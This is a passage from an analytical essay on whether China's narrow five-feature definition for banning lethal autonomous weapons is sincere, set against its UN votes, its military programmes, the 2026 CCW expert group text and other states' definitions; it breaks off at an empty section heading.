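Critics can fairly point out that these resolutions asked for little. In 2023, states that voted in favour were asking for a report. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few highly militarized states, which it did not name, had forced cuts to the 2024 text. The campaign called the result "a modest approach", and used the same words a year later in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). None of the four resolutions would have bound China to anything, so a government eager for a ban could have voted for all of them.

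China may have objected to the forum. In October 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that weapon systems should remain under human control and that the Convention was the most appropriate place to discuss autonomous ones. The 2023 and 2024 resolutions both gave the General Assembly a larger role, so a state that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva had a reason not to support them. An objection to the forum explains the later votes less well. The 2025 resolution encouraged further exchanges without saying where, but its main request was for the Convention's parties to finish the work they had started. The 2026 resolution also directed its call for negotiations to those parties.

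Timing better explains the abstention in 2026, because China had said it would negotiate only when conditions were mature. The expert group had met one of China's conditions in September, when it agreed on a characterization with China's support, but there was still no agreement on the scope of regulation. Three weeks after abstaining, China expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to the account Antena 3 relayed. De Roucy-Rochegonde's phrase describes this sequence well, whatever the motive.

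An abstention is weak evidence of bad faith, though. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine also abstained in 2024. Human Rights Watch named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as military powers that had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations, but it did not name China. It helped to found Stop Killer Robots and has no evident reason to leave China out.

China's record on two related resolutions of December 2025 also complicates this view. One convened informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. Five states opposed it and five abstained, and China was in neither group. The other demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The other four permanent members of the Security Council voted against it, but China did not.

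### Summits on military AI

Since 2023 governments have also met at summits on the responsible military use of AI, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, which produce voluntary documents. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined a call to action that contained few demands. It sent a representative to Seoul in September 2024 but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported. In February 2026, in the Spanish city of A Coruña, China and the United States were among the 50 of 85 participating countries that did not sign the declaration.

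This sequence fits the critics' account, since China signed the vaguest document and declined the more specific ones. But a refusal to sign does not show which sentence a government objected to, or whether it just disliked the hosts' initiative. For example, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi Jinping agreed to that principle in a bilateral meeting with President Biden.

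### What the Chinese military is developing

In January 2024, Human Rights Watch listed China among the states investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons for air, land and sea, but it did not name a Chinese weapon. More specific evidence comes from public displays and procurement records.

At its military parade in September 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged ground robots. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. Parades and broadcasts like these show what the military wants others to believe it can do, but they reveal little about the software, especially whether a person approves each strike.

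In October 2025 Reuters published *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, an investigation based on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that could carry out combat-support tasks by itself, using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters also found a November 2024 tender in which China's military sought robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether the military had received the robot dogs, and a patent does not prove that anyone has built the invention.

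These sources document a broad effort to give Chinese weapons and vehicles more autonomy, including prototypes and some purchases. They do not document a Chinese weapon in service that chooses and kills people without human approval, although secrecy would make one hard to detect. None of them describes a weapon with all five features. A soldier who controls 200 drones cannot watch each one closely, but he still counts as a human in control under China's definition, which sets no minimum level of control.

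### What would count as evidence of intent

China's swarm contest, robot dogs and parade drones give little evidence about whether it drafted its definition to deceive. If it did, we would expect it to keep developing autonomous weapons that lack at least one of the five features. We would expect the same if China sincerely wanted to ban only uncontrollable, indiscriminate weapons that change by themselves, and regarded the rest as legitimate. The programmes do show that the ban would interfere with few of China's plans, perhaps none.

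China's votes and summit choices are slightly better evidence, because a government that wanted even a narrow treaty soon would have had reasons to vote for negotiations. They suggest that China is in no hurry, but that could be for many reasons, including a wish to see what its rivals will accept. None of these reasons explains why China chose five features in 2018 and required a weapon to have all of them to count as unacceptable.

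Direct evidence of intent would have to come from the drafting. It might be an internal memorandum in which officials compared the list with Chinese weapons and added conditions until none were covered, or instructions to the delegation to seek credit for a ban while protecting particular programmes. A Chinese military author might also describe the proposal as a success for legal warfare. Kania, Acheson and de Roucy-Rochegonde produce nothing of this kind, and no such document appears to be public. The doctrine of legal warfare makes the suspicion reasonable, but it describes the military's general approach to international law and is not evidence of who wrote this definition or why.

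There is better evidence that China knew how narrow its definition was. Kania publicly pointed out the exemptions in April 2018, yet China circulated nearly the same wording four years later and defended it against Canada's questions. If the gap was an accident, China had ample opportunity to close it. China evidently accepts that its ban is narrow, but perhaps because it thinks a narrow ban is the right one.

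The talks due to run until 2028 could produce better evidence of China's intent. In 2022 China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so other states could propose that a weapon with an unreliable recall link still counts as impossible to terminate, or that one which learns new behaviour in the field counts as evolving even if its maker expected it to. If China accepted such changes when they affected weapons it was developing, the charge of deception would be much weaker. If it narrowed a criterion each time a Chinese weapon came close to meeting it, that pattern would be hard to explain by a sincere wish for a narrow ban.

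## The view that China's position is sincere and reasoned

Chinese diplomats do not accept that their definition is narrow. "They think it is necessary," Jinghan Zeng, a professor of China and international studies at Lancaster University, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023 (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023, uncorrected transcript). Zeng disagreed with them, so he had no obvious reason to present their view favorably. The diplomats base their case partly on arguments in China's 2022 working paper and partly on a prediction about future weapons.

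### The reasons China gave in 2022

China first argued that the Convention does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons. It concluded that the talks should concern weapons that can kill autonomously, and that moving away from lethality would be contrary to the Convention's goal. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The Convention's full title refers to weapons that are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects, and a weapon can injure excessively without killing. For example, the protocol that China uses as its model bans lasers designed to blind people.

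China also argued that, because much of the technology in autonomous weapons has civilian uses, a broader discussion would raise more concerns and disagreements and be less likely to produce any outcome. This is a serious point in a forum that works by consensus. A government that wanted some ban, and expected others to veto a broad one, could sensibly propose a narrow one.

China said in the paper that autonomy mainly reduces an armed force's dependence on people and outside resources, and helps a weapon adapt, survive and complete the mission humans gave it. It saw no humanitarian concern when autonomy played no part in the "killing chain", as in a drone that only collects intelligence.

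That last claim is too strong, because intelligence leads to strikes. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If software identifies the wrong house as a target, someone may bomb it. China describes the killing chain as observation, orientation, decision and action, so a reconnaissance drone seems to be part of it. Leaving such drones out of a ban on autonomous weapons is still reasonable, since they cannot attack anything.

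China opposed a broad ban. It argued that a weapon may be autonomous at some links in the killing chain but not others, and that such a weapon will not necessarily have indiscriminate effects. For example, a missile might steer itself after an officer has chosen its target. In China's view, general prohibitions could cover weapons like this, and so weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully. China therefore wanted to prohibit weapons that "clearly have anti-human characteristics", meaning those with all five features, and to regulate the rest.

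Defenders of China's position can fairly complain that critics look only at the ban. China also asked countries to restrain their own research and development, to train the people who build and use autonomous weapons, and to keep humans involved throughout a weapon's life. It suggested that states might agree on ethical norms first, because the technology was changing quickly. These measures would at least apply to weapons that armies have. But they depend on self-restraint, and China would let each country choose its own measures.

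The 2022 paper does not explain why China's concerns had narrowed. In 2016, China doubted that autonomous weapons in general could tell soldiers from civilians. In 2022, it limited its proposed ban to weapons that kill regardless of target, so the ban would not cover a weapon that tries to make that distinction but often fails. Better sensors might justify the change, but China did not argue that they had solved the problem.

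### What Chinese delegates expect

In a 2023 study in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, Qiao-Franco and Bode tried to explain how China could repeatedly support a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover. They drew on practice theory, an approach to studying how routine activities in an institution, such as testing a weapon or drafting a statement, shape ideas of what is acceptable. They examined Chinese practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, and found that these practices pushed China toward different positions.

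They also interviewed Chinese delegates to the expert group. The delegates did not consider the definition narrow, because they thought rapid advances could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces the relevant passage.

If the delegates are right, critics should not judge the ban only by today's weapons. It might even help that no army has the banned weapon yet, since no government would have to give anything up and the weapon would not yet have manufacturers and generals to defend it.

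Qiao-Franco and Bode were not persuaded that the definition was broad enough, and described its threshold as extremely high and China's position as ambivalent. But they also saw the narrow definition as a way to separate the weapons China would ban from the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". A government could make that distinction in good faith and still be wrong about which weapons to ban.

The interviews are limited evidence of what the delegates believe, because diplomats can hardly tell a researcher that their own government's definition is too narrow, even if they think so. The delegates' prediction is easier to check. Many drones in the war in Ukraine now have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. At the expert group's session on 31 August 2026, Stop Killer Robots warned of growing reports of systems that could detect and kill people autonomously,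 according to the United Nations transcript.

The delegates were therefore probably right that human oversight would shrink. But weapons are moving towards meeting only part of China's definition. Neither account describes a weapon that attacks regardless of target, or one that acquires abilities its makers did not expect.

### Fear of American weapons and of losing control

Bode, Huelss and colleagues, including Qiao-Franco, compared China, Russia and the United States in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) and concluded that China's concerns were mainly geopolitical. In 2021 China warned that technologically advanced states could use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". Many Chinese analysts had watched the United States defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and later use drones across the Middle East, and they regarded it as the leader in the technologies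 behind autonomous weapons. A ban might restrain such an adversary.

Other sources support this account. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a policy paper based on Chinese-language scholarship, found that Chinese strategists treat the United States as a benchmark and a role model, and that American success in AI has become a main source of anxiety. The South China Morning Post reported that China's ambassador, presenting the country's paper on military AI in December 2021, opposed using the technology to seek "absolute military superiority".

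China's support for a ban can be both selfish and sincere. A country that fears losing an arms race has a good reason to want the race stopped, and Zeng judged China to be some way behind the United States in autonomous weapons. Bode and colleagues nevertheless saw little urgency in the Chinese delegation when they observed the expert group's meetings. They also found no publicly accessible Chinese law against developing the weapons, though China may have unpublished internal rules. China could forbid its own forces to build weapons with all five features without waiting for a treaty, and it would give up nothing by doing so if no one in China wants such weapons.

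China's leaders also have a domestic reason to fear uncontrollable weapons. Zeng told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the Chinese military strongly emphasises control and its own obedience to the regime. He mentioned an early Chinese chatbot that gave politically unwelcome answers, and asked how the Communist Party would keep full control of such a system inside the military. A weapon that learned unexpected behaviour and that nobody could stop would be a political danger to the party as well as a military one.

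In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) mapped official, military and academic writing in China and identified party-led human control as one of its defining principles. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the termination and evolution features reflect a real fear. The concern about evolution isn't unique to China. INHR, an organization that convenes experts from leading AI weapon states, told the expert group in August 2026 that human control also depends on whether people can understand and direct a system whose behaviour may change over time.

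But Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also found that China uses ambiguity strategically, to balance international cooperation with national security. Critics of the five features suspect the same thing. The two findings are compatible, since a government can fear uncontrollable weapons and still want its promises about them to be vague.

### Disagreement inside China

Zeng's research on Chinese debates led him to criticize the five features. He thought China had set the bar too high: "so far, no such weapon exists, so what are we going to ban?" He knew of no weapon that could not be terminated, and he thought the evolution feature raised considerable regulatory challenges.

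Zeng also doubted that China had one coherent definition. Its diplomats want an internationally agreed definition and a leading part in writing the rules, while military actors want fewer rules so that they can develop a more advanced force. Within the military, some put human control first, while others argue that China can gain an advantage over the United States only by removing humans as far as possible. Zeng did not know whether those who wanted more freedom had more influence.

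If he is right, "China" may have no single motive to judge as sincere or insincere. A diplomat could believe in the ban while a general tolerated it because it covered none of the weapons the military planned. A definition that needed approval from both would probably be narrow even if nobody intended to deceive anyone. This would account for both the delegates' apparent conviction and the military's continued investment in autonomy. It is only a possible explanation, because neither Zeng nor Qiao-Franco and Bode trace how officials drafted the five features.

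### China's statements from August to November 2026

On 31 August 2026, the first day of the expert group's final session, China commented on paragraph 25 of the draft report, which contained the characterization. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the delegate said that too narrow a scope would create loopholes, while too broad a scope would hinder future technology. The delegate also wanted to exclude long-standing technologies and conventional weapons that international law already regulated.

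China generally supported the paragraph but proposed two changes, both of which would have narrowed it. It wanted to delete the sentence stating that a weapon remained within the characterization even if a human had designed or programmed it with a set of potential targets. China called this wording vague and feared that it might cover weapons with human intervention, such as missiles.

The next sentence of the draft already addressed much of that worry by excluding weapons whose operators determined the specific target or group of targets. A missile fired at a particular ship would have been outside the characterization with or without China's change. The deletion would have mattered more for weapons that receive only a category of targets, such as the Harpy, which searches for radar signals. Without the deleted sentence, the Harpy's owner could have argued more easily that a human had already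 made the choice. Pakistan's delegate called the sentence China wanted to remove "the heart of the paragraph".

China also proposed specifying that the weapons under discussion are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. It agreed with Russia that lethality depends on what a weapon is designed to do. The new wording would be narrower than China's lethality criterion in 2018 and 2022, which concerned the payload. It would probably exclude the Harpy, which is designed to destroy radars, even if the explosion killed the people operating them. It would also encourage manufacturers to describe their weapons as designed for use against equipment.

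In den Bosch, the chair, resisted both changes. He warned that removing parts of the paragraph would "tear apart the text", and he was reluctant to add a reference to design. On Thursday 3 September he circulated a revised report but asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25 yet because he was still thinking about it, according to that morning's United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report the next day, with China's agreement.

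China did not mention impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing or evolution in its comments on paragraph 25. This omission is not evidence that China had abandoned them, because the paragraph set the scope of the talks, and since 2022 China has used the five features only to identify the weapons it would ban.

The other evidence on whether China still holds to the five features is indirect. In his March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Mako found no new working papers or change of rhetoric in the expert group's consultations up to early 2026. China's later comments on paragraph 25 do not withdraw the definition, so China probably still holds to it.

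China sounded more cooperative about the next step. It welcomed the group's report in September, and in November it reportedly supported a new protocol, or was at least open to one. Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms-producing countries that opposed binding rules, and does not name China. This is modest evidence of good faith, because China could easily have joined the objectors. But a state can support a protocol while intending to keep its prohibitions very narrow, and the November mandate did not require China to say what it would prohibit.

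### Whether future weapons explain the five conditions

Suppose the Chinese delegates are right, and the United States soon fields a weapon that no human oversees. China's ban would cover it only if it also killed regardless of target and developed abilities beyond human expectations. A more likely American weapon would search for particular targets, such as ships or air defences, and run software that its testers had approved. China's ban would allow that weapon even though no human oversaw it.

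The delegates' prediction therefore supports a different ban from the one China proposed. It explains why a government might want to prohibit weapons that don't exist yet and might worry about machines that learn, but not why a weapon without human oversight must have four other features before states prohibit it. China's fear of American power makes that requirement harder to understand, because a country worried about American autonomous weapons should want a definition that the Pentagon could not avoid by giving each weapon a list of targets.

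Combining some of the features makes sense because most of them, used alone, would make a ban absurdly broad. A rifle is lethal, nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a reconnaissance drone might learn in flight without harming anyone.

But a definition can avoid that problem without requiring all five features. China could have proposed a ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control and that nobody can stop, if they either kill regardless of target or evolve beyond human expectations. This would cover a learning swarm with a list of targets and a crude drone that attacked every person it detected. It would not cover the Harpy, the torpedo mine or the Kargu-2. Of the existing weapons in the coverage test, it might add only the anti-personnel landmine, which China could exclude as automatic. Countries would therefore keep nearly all the weapons that China's argument about legitimate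 defence could protect. The 2022 paper gives no reason for requiring both features.

The need for consensus is a better explanation. Governments disagree about what makes an autonomous weapon unacceptable, and a weapon with every alarming feature should have the fewest defenders. China may have hoped for a prohibition that nobody could oppose. This has not worked so far, since Russia still sees no convincing case for any new prohibition. If China meant the ban as a first step, it could also have proposed a way to add other weapons later. It did invite more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but those would only clarify two of the five conditions.

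According to Bode and colleagues, China also backed a simpler formula in 2021, a worldwide commitment against developing fully autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without "human suspension at any time". Their summary quotes only those five words, so the commitment's exact scope is uncertain. On its face, it would cover development as well as use, and would prohibit the unsupervised weapon that the delegates predicted unless a human could suspend it at any time. The following year, China made the possibility of suspension a condition for "acceptable" weapons but did not propose banning every weapon that failed to meet it.

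## The view that other military powers do the same

A defender of China's definition could argue that it is not unusual. Between 2016 and 2019, France, Britain, Germany and Russia all described autonomous weapons in ways that excluded most or all of the weapons their own armed forces had. The United States used a much broader definition, but it opposed a ban, so the definition did little to constrain it.

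### How other governments defined the weapons

| Government and date | Wording | What a weapon needs in order to count |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2016 | "a total absence of human supervision" | No communication or control link with the military chain of command |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" | A grasp of what its commander wants |
| Germany, 2018 | Weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment" | No human part even in the decision to use it |
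| Russia, 2019 | "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" | No involvement of an operator, and not being a munition |
| United States, 2023 | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | The ability to select and attack by itself once activated |

The British wording comes from the Ministry of Defence's doctrine on unmanned aircraft. It defined an autonomous aircraft as one that could understand what its commander was trying to achieve and choose a course of action to achieve it. It classed anything simpler as automated. No weapon could meet this definition in 2017, though software agents that act on loosely worded instructions have since made the idea more plausible. The definition made it easy for the government to give its assurances that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

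A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition differed from those of most other governments. The ministry at first refused to change it. By 2023 the ministry had no official definition, and it argued that an overly narrow one could quickly become outdated.

At the expert group's first meeting, in November 2017, France and Italy argued that the term covered only future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*. In 2018, Germany treated the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as indispensable to autonomy. This requirement is arguably harder to meet than China's evolution feature, since a machine could behave in ways its makers didn't expect without being self-aware.

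France and Germany also proposed a ban on similar terms. In July 2022, the same month China circulated its second version of the five features, they joined five other European states in proposing to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and to regulate the rest. Armies have little use for weapons outside their command, and none of the six existing weapons in the coverage test clearly falls under this ban, because soldiers launch a Harpy or lay a landmine under orders.

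The European ban, then, covered almost no existing weapons, much like China's, but it might have covered more future ones. A learning swarm that nobody can recall is arguably outside human control even if it has a list of targets, and the Europeans did not limit their ban to weapons that also kill indiscriminately.

Russia's definition has an unusual exemption for "ordnance". Loitering munitions such as the Harpy and the Kargu-2 destroy themselves when they strike, so a lawyer could call them ordnance and exclude them, however autonomous they are. But Russia rejects new rules of any kind, so its definition limits what other governments can discuss, not the scope of a ban that Russia supports.

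The American definition, by contrast, covers both the Harpy and the Phalanx. It comes from a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so intervention by another machine does not count (Sari, 2026). However, the directive is internal policy that requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. It does not forbid these weapons, and a government can easily accept a broad definition when no prohibition depends on it.

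The Europeans have since changed their position. On 31 August 2026, France told the expert group that the characterization should be broad and technologically neutral and include weapons that damage objects. France and Germany also joined a statement, read out by Brazil, in which 39 parties endorsed the existing draft as a basis for negotiations (the United Nations transcript of that morning). The comparison with China is therefore strongest for the years up to 2022.

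### Separate duties in place of joint conditions

By then the talks centred on the chair's rolling text. The draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon qualifies even if an operator set the parameters of its targets or its use kills no one.

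This definition is also cumulative, since a weapon must perform all three functions. Identification had earlier been an alternative, and Norway considered it a big concession to make it a requirement. But identifying, selecting and engaging are steps in a single attack, and a weapon that finds its own targets will normally perform them all. China's five features aren't linked in this way. For example, a weapon that learns can still be possible to stop, and an unstoppable weapon doesn't have to kill indiscriminately.

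The December draft also treated learning and termination separately, whereas China made them joint conditions of a ban. Under the draft, states should ensure that they can deactivate any lethal autonomous weapon in good time, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. A weapon that fails either requirement does not meet the draft's standard, whatever its other features.

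The learning swarm with a target list, which China would not ban, would fail both requirements. The draft would also prohibit using the swarm if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. A commander could hardly do that, because the swarm keeps acquiring unexpected abilities.

These requirements have weaknesses of their own. The draft uses "should" for them. A weapon with a self-destruct timer would also meet the deactivation requirement even if no one could recall it. China's condition for "acceptable" weapons is stricter on this point, at least on paper, because people must be able to suspend such a weapon at any time.

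The text the group adopted on 4 September 2026 kept the three functions and the combination of prohibitions and regulations. It lost much else, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) recorded.

| Matter | December 2025 draft | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of life | Not necessary | The weapon must be capable of it, but need not cause it |
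| Targets that people choose beforehand | Setting target parameters does not exclude a weapon | Choosing the specific target, or a "specific group of targets", does |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account | References removed |
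| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not named; the July 2026 draft required them | Removed |

Human Rights Watch attributed the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Removing the paragraph on making and stockpiling also brought the text closer to the ban China had offered in 2018, which covered only use.

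### Whether the weapon must kill

States had argued about the word "lethal" for about a decade. During the September 2025 session, in den Bosch defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, then dropped the definition and kept only the assurance that a weapon could qualify without killing anyone, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

In August 2026 the United States wanted the characterization to specify that the weapon engages a target "with lethal force". Russia preferred "causing death to a person", arguing that the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons and that without such words the text would cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure. India and Israel supported the American wording, and China agreed with Russia that lethality was essential.

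The American and Russian proposals are less alike than they look. Force can be lethal even when nobody dies, so the American wording could cover a Harpy whose warhead hit an unattended radar. Russia's wording, read literally, requires a death, so it would exclude a drone that fired at a soldier and only wounded him.

The best objection to this came from Norway, which said that nobody could tell whether a weapon belonged to the class until someone had fired it and seen the effects. Israel also wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", as is common in definitions of weapons. Norway answered that design intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that soldiers can use for several purposes. France and Austria objected to defining lethality at all, because humanitarian law has no such category.

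Still, the Americans and Russians had a reasonable case for including the word "lethal" somewhere. The mandate refers to lethal autonomous weapon systems, and a characterization without any lethality requirement could cover weapons that cannot kill. The difficulty was including the word without exempting every weapon whose manufacturer describes it as anti-radar or anti-tank.

In den Bosch solved this by treating lethality as a capability. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said for the record before the adoption that the words "is capable of" applied to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A system's purpose and primary function did not matter, and the group had not adopted the proposals that relied on them. The Harpy therefore qualifies if its warhead can kill a radar crew. This reading is close to China's original payload criterion and broader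 than the wording China asked for in August.

### Who chooses a "group of targets"

The exclusion of weapons whose operators had determined the specific target or group of targets did more to limit how many weapons the text would cover. Brazil understood it as a way to leave out fire-and-forget munitions, which have existed for a long time. Norway thought the characterization could include such munitions without harm, because they raise no particular concern about human control. It accepted the exclusion as a compromise but called the new draft "a marked step back".

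Pakistan's delegate explained how this exclusion could undo the sentence that China wanted to delete, which kept a weapon within the characterization even if a human had set its potential targets. He pointed out that armed forces determine groups of targets by their characteristics. An officer might, for instance, tell a munition to attack anything shaped like a tank. If that description counts as a group of targets, a human has determined the group and the weapon is excluded, even though the machine decides which tanks to hit and when. With such weapons excluded, the characterization would capture "very little".

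He thought the most important example was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time. Such weapons were the reason for the talks, yet they would have been left out. Pakistan preferred the chair's March wording, which required people to choose "the specific target or targets" and did not mention groups. Failing that, it wanted a shared understanding on the record that a group defined only by its characteristics was not specific.

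In den Bosch had already proposed changing the phrase to "specific group of targets". The Red Cross suggested "group of specific targets" instead. A person would then have to choose each object in the group, even if several stood together, and "tanks in general" could not count as a group. Switzerland, Austria, Norway and Brazil supported the change. Switzerland worried that the chair's version could cover all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period.

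In den Bosch, the chair, had deliberately avoided the Red Cross's word order. He explained that this order would treat the members of a group as individual targets, which would make the mention of a group unnecessary. This was more or less what the Red Cross wanted. Russia was willing to accept the chair's version but not the Red Cross's.

The chair's word order prevailed, but the phrase took the Red Cross's meaning. In den Bosch recorded on 4 September that it referred to a grouping that the personnel had determined themselves, such as a particular formation they had identified. If a person chose only a category and the system determined which objects in it to engage, the weapon still fell within the characterization. He invited comments, but only Turkey spoke, and only about other paragraphs.

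Pakistan got the understanding it had asked for. That understanding is weaker protection than clear wording, because a government could later argue that the phrase allows a broader exclusion and that a chair's explanation does not bind anyone. But negotiators of a future instrument could cite the explanation as evidence of what the group meant.

Brazil shared Ireland's concern about weapons that search for a long time, and wanted the exclusion to apply only when people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The explanation In den Bosch gave did not address time, so under it a munition sent after one identified formation is excluded no matter how long it searches.

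Applied to the weapons from the coverage test, the characterization as he explained it gives these results:

| Weapon | Within the characterization? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes, when its crew gives it only a category of radars | The weapon finds the particular radar |
| Phalanx | Disputed | It picks out missiles itself, but under supervision, and some states wanted such guns left out |
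| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Probably | It attacks a submarine that no one has individually chosen |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Accounts differ on whether an operator decides on the strike |
| Drone with terminal guidance | No | The pilot picks the target |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Disputed | States may deny that a pressure switch "identifies" anyone |
| Learning swarm, with or without a target list | Yes | The swarm decides what to attack |

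So the characterization covers real weapons, but whether the September text is any less hollow than China's ban depends on its prohibitions.

### Prohibitions that repeat existing law

The December draft prohibited several acts that were already unlawful. These included using lethal autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also included attacking civilians and using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

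States had agreed to similar statements before. In 2023 the expert group concluded that no one should deploy an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution *A/RES/80/57*, on which China abstained, reaffirms that a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law "must not be used". The United States and several allies proposed similar draft articles in 2023.

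A prohibition like this can ban as little as a cumulative definition does, because the treaty covers the weapon but forbids only what was already forbidden. A state accused of owning an unlawful weapon can reply that it could use the weapon lawfully in some setting, such as against warships on the open sea. That argument would keep the Harpy and the torpedo mine legal, and probably most other weapons that any army would buy.

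Governments that do not want new law therefore have little reason to object. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Russia and the United States, among others, considered existing law sufficient (interview with in den Bosch, relayed by the Indian outlet ThePrint). During the final session Turkey repeatedly asked for confirmation that the text created no new obligations. Portugal, which was happy with the draft, told the group that it was neither codifying nor developing international law (United Nations transcript of 3 September).

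In *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended two additions to the text so that it would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The Red Cross found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

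Its other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Some civilian objects are lawful targets only for a time. For example, a bus carrying soldiers may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

A ban on targeting people would pass the coverage test. It would cover the anti-personnel landmine if the landmine counts as an autonomous weapon, and the Kargu-2 if it attacks people without an operator's decision. It would also cover the crude drone that attacks anyone its camera detects, even if the drone never learns. Armed forces would have to give up something they could otherwise defend case by case, which is probably why the ban was difficult to include. In den Bosch mentioned neither addition when he presented the main changes to his draft on 3 September.

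### What restatement can still add

The Red Cross nonetheless wanted to keep the rules that repeat existing law. It thought it essential to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, because this prohibition turns the general rule against indiscriminate attacks into something a commander can apply. The commander has to consider how long the weapon will search, how large an area it will cover and how many attacks it may make. The general rule implies these questions, but a government can more easily ignore them if no text spells them out.

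Restating a rule can also bind states that never accepted the original. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It objected when the draft used the treaty's language, and accepted the final text on the understanding that each state would review weapons only as its own obligations required. Turkey would not have needed this reservation if restating a rule never had any effect.

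Design duties may be the most valuable addition. Existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks but does not specifically require engineers to include a way to deactivate a weapon or to prevent it from rewriting its mission. The December draft included both requirements and required states to take its rules into account from the design stage. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch called the structure of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Human Rights Watch, 2026).

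This argument was stronger in December than after the September session, which removed the text's references to design, development and predictability. Some detail remained. Turkey's closing statement refers to paragraphs on legal reviews and on human-authorized mission parameters, though Turkey denied that either created a new obligation. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

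Repeating the law also risks weakening it, as in den Bosch found with the paragraph on making and stockpiling. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have turned an existing duty into a recommendation. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations, to the regret of Austria, Belgium and Brazil.

### A difference of degree and a difference of kind

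China differs from the other military powers only in degree when bans are judged by how many existing weapons they would remove. The European proposal of 2022 would probably have removed none, and the September prohibitions would probably remove none either, except perhaps in particular uses. Britain's old definition was at least as far from describing real weapons as China's five features are. A narrow definition is therefore poor evidence of deception by itself, because by that standard Britain, France and Germany would be deceptive too.

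China's ban does have a different kind of structure. The other texts treat each of a weapon's defects as a separate reason for concern, so a weapon that nobody can stop doesn't become more acceptable because it is selective. Under China's definition, a weapon that lacks even one of the listed defects isn't banned.

China has also kept its definition for longer. Britain abandoned its wording, and France and Germany now support a characterization that covers weapons already in service. China accepted that characterization too, but has not withdrawn its five conditions for a ban.

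## Whether narrow bans widen over time

A ban that covers no existing weapon could still be worth having if states later widened it. That possibility is the most obvious argument for accepting China's terms, though China hasn't promised to widen the ban. The opposite worry is that states often go no further than their first agreement.

### Two theories of the weak treaty

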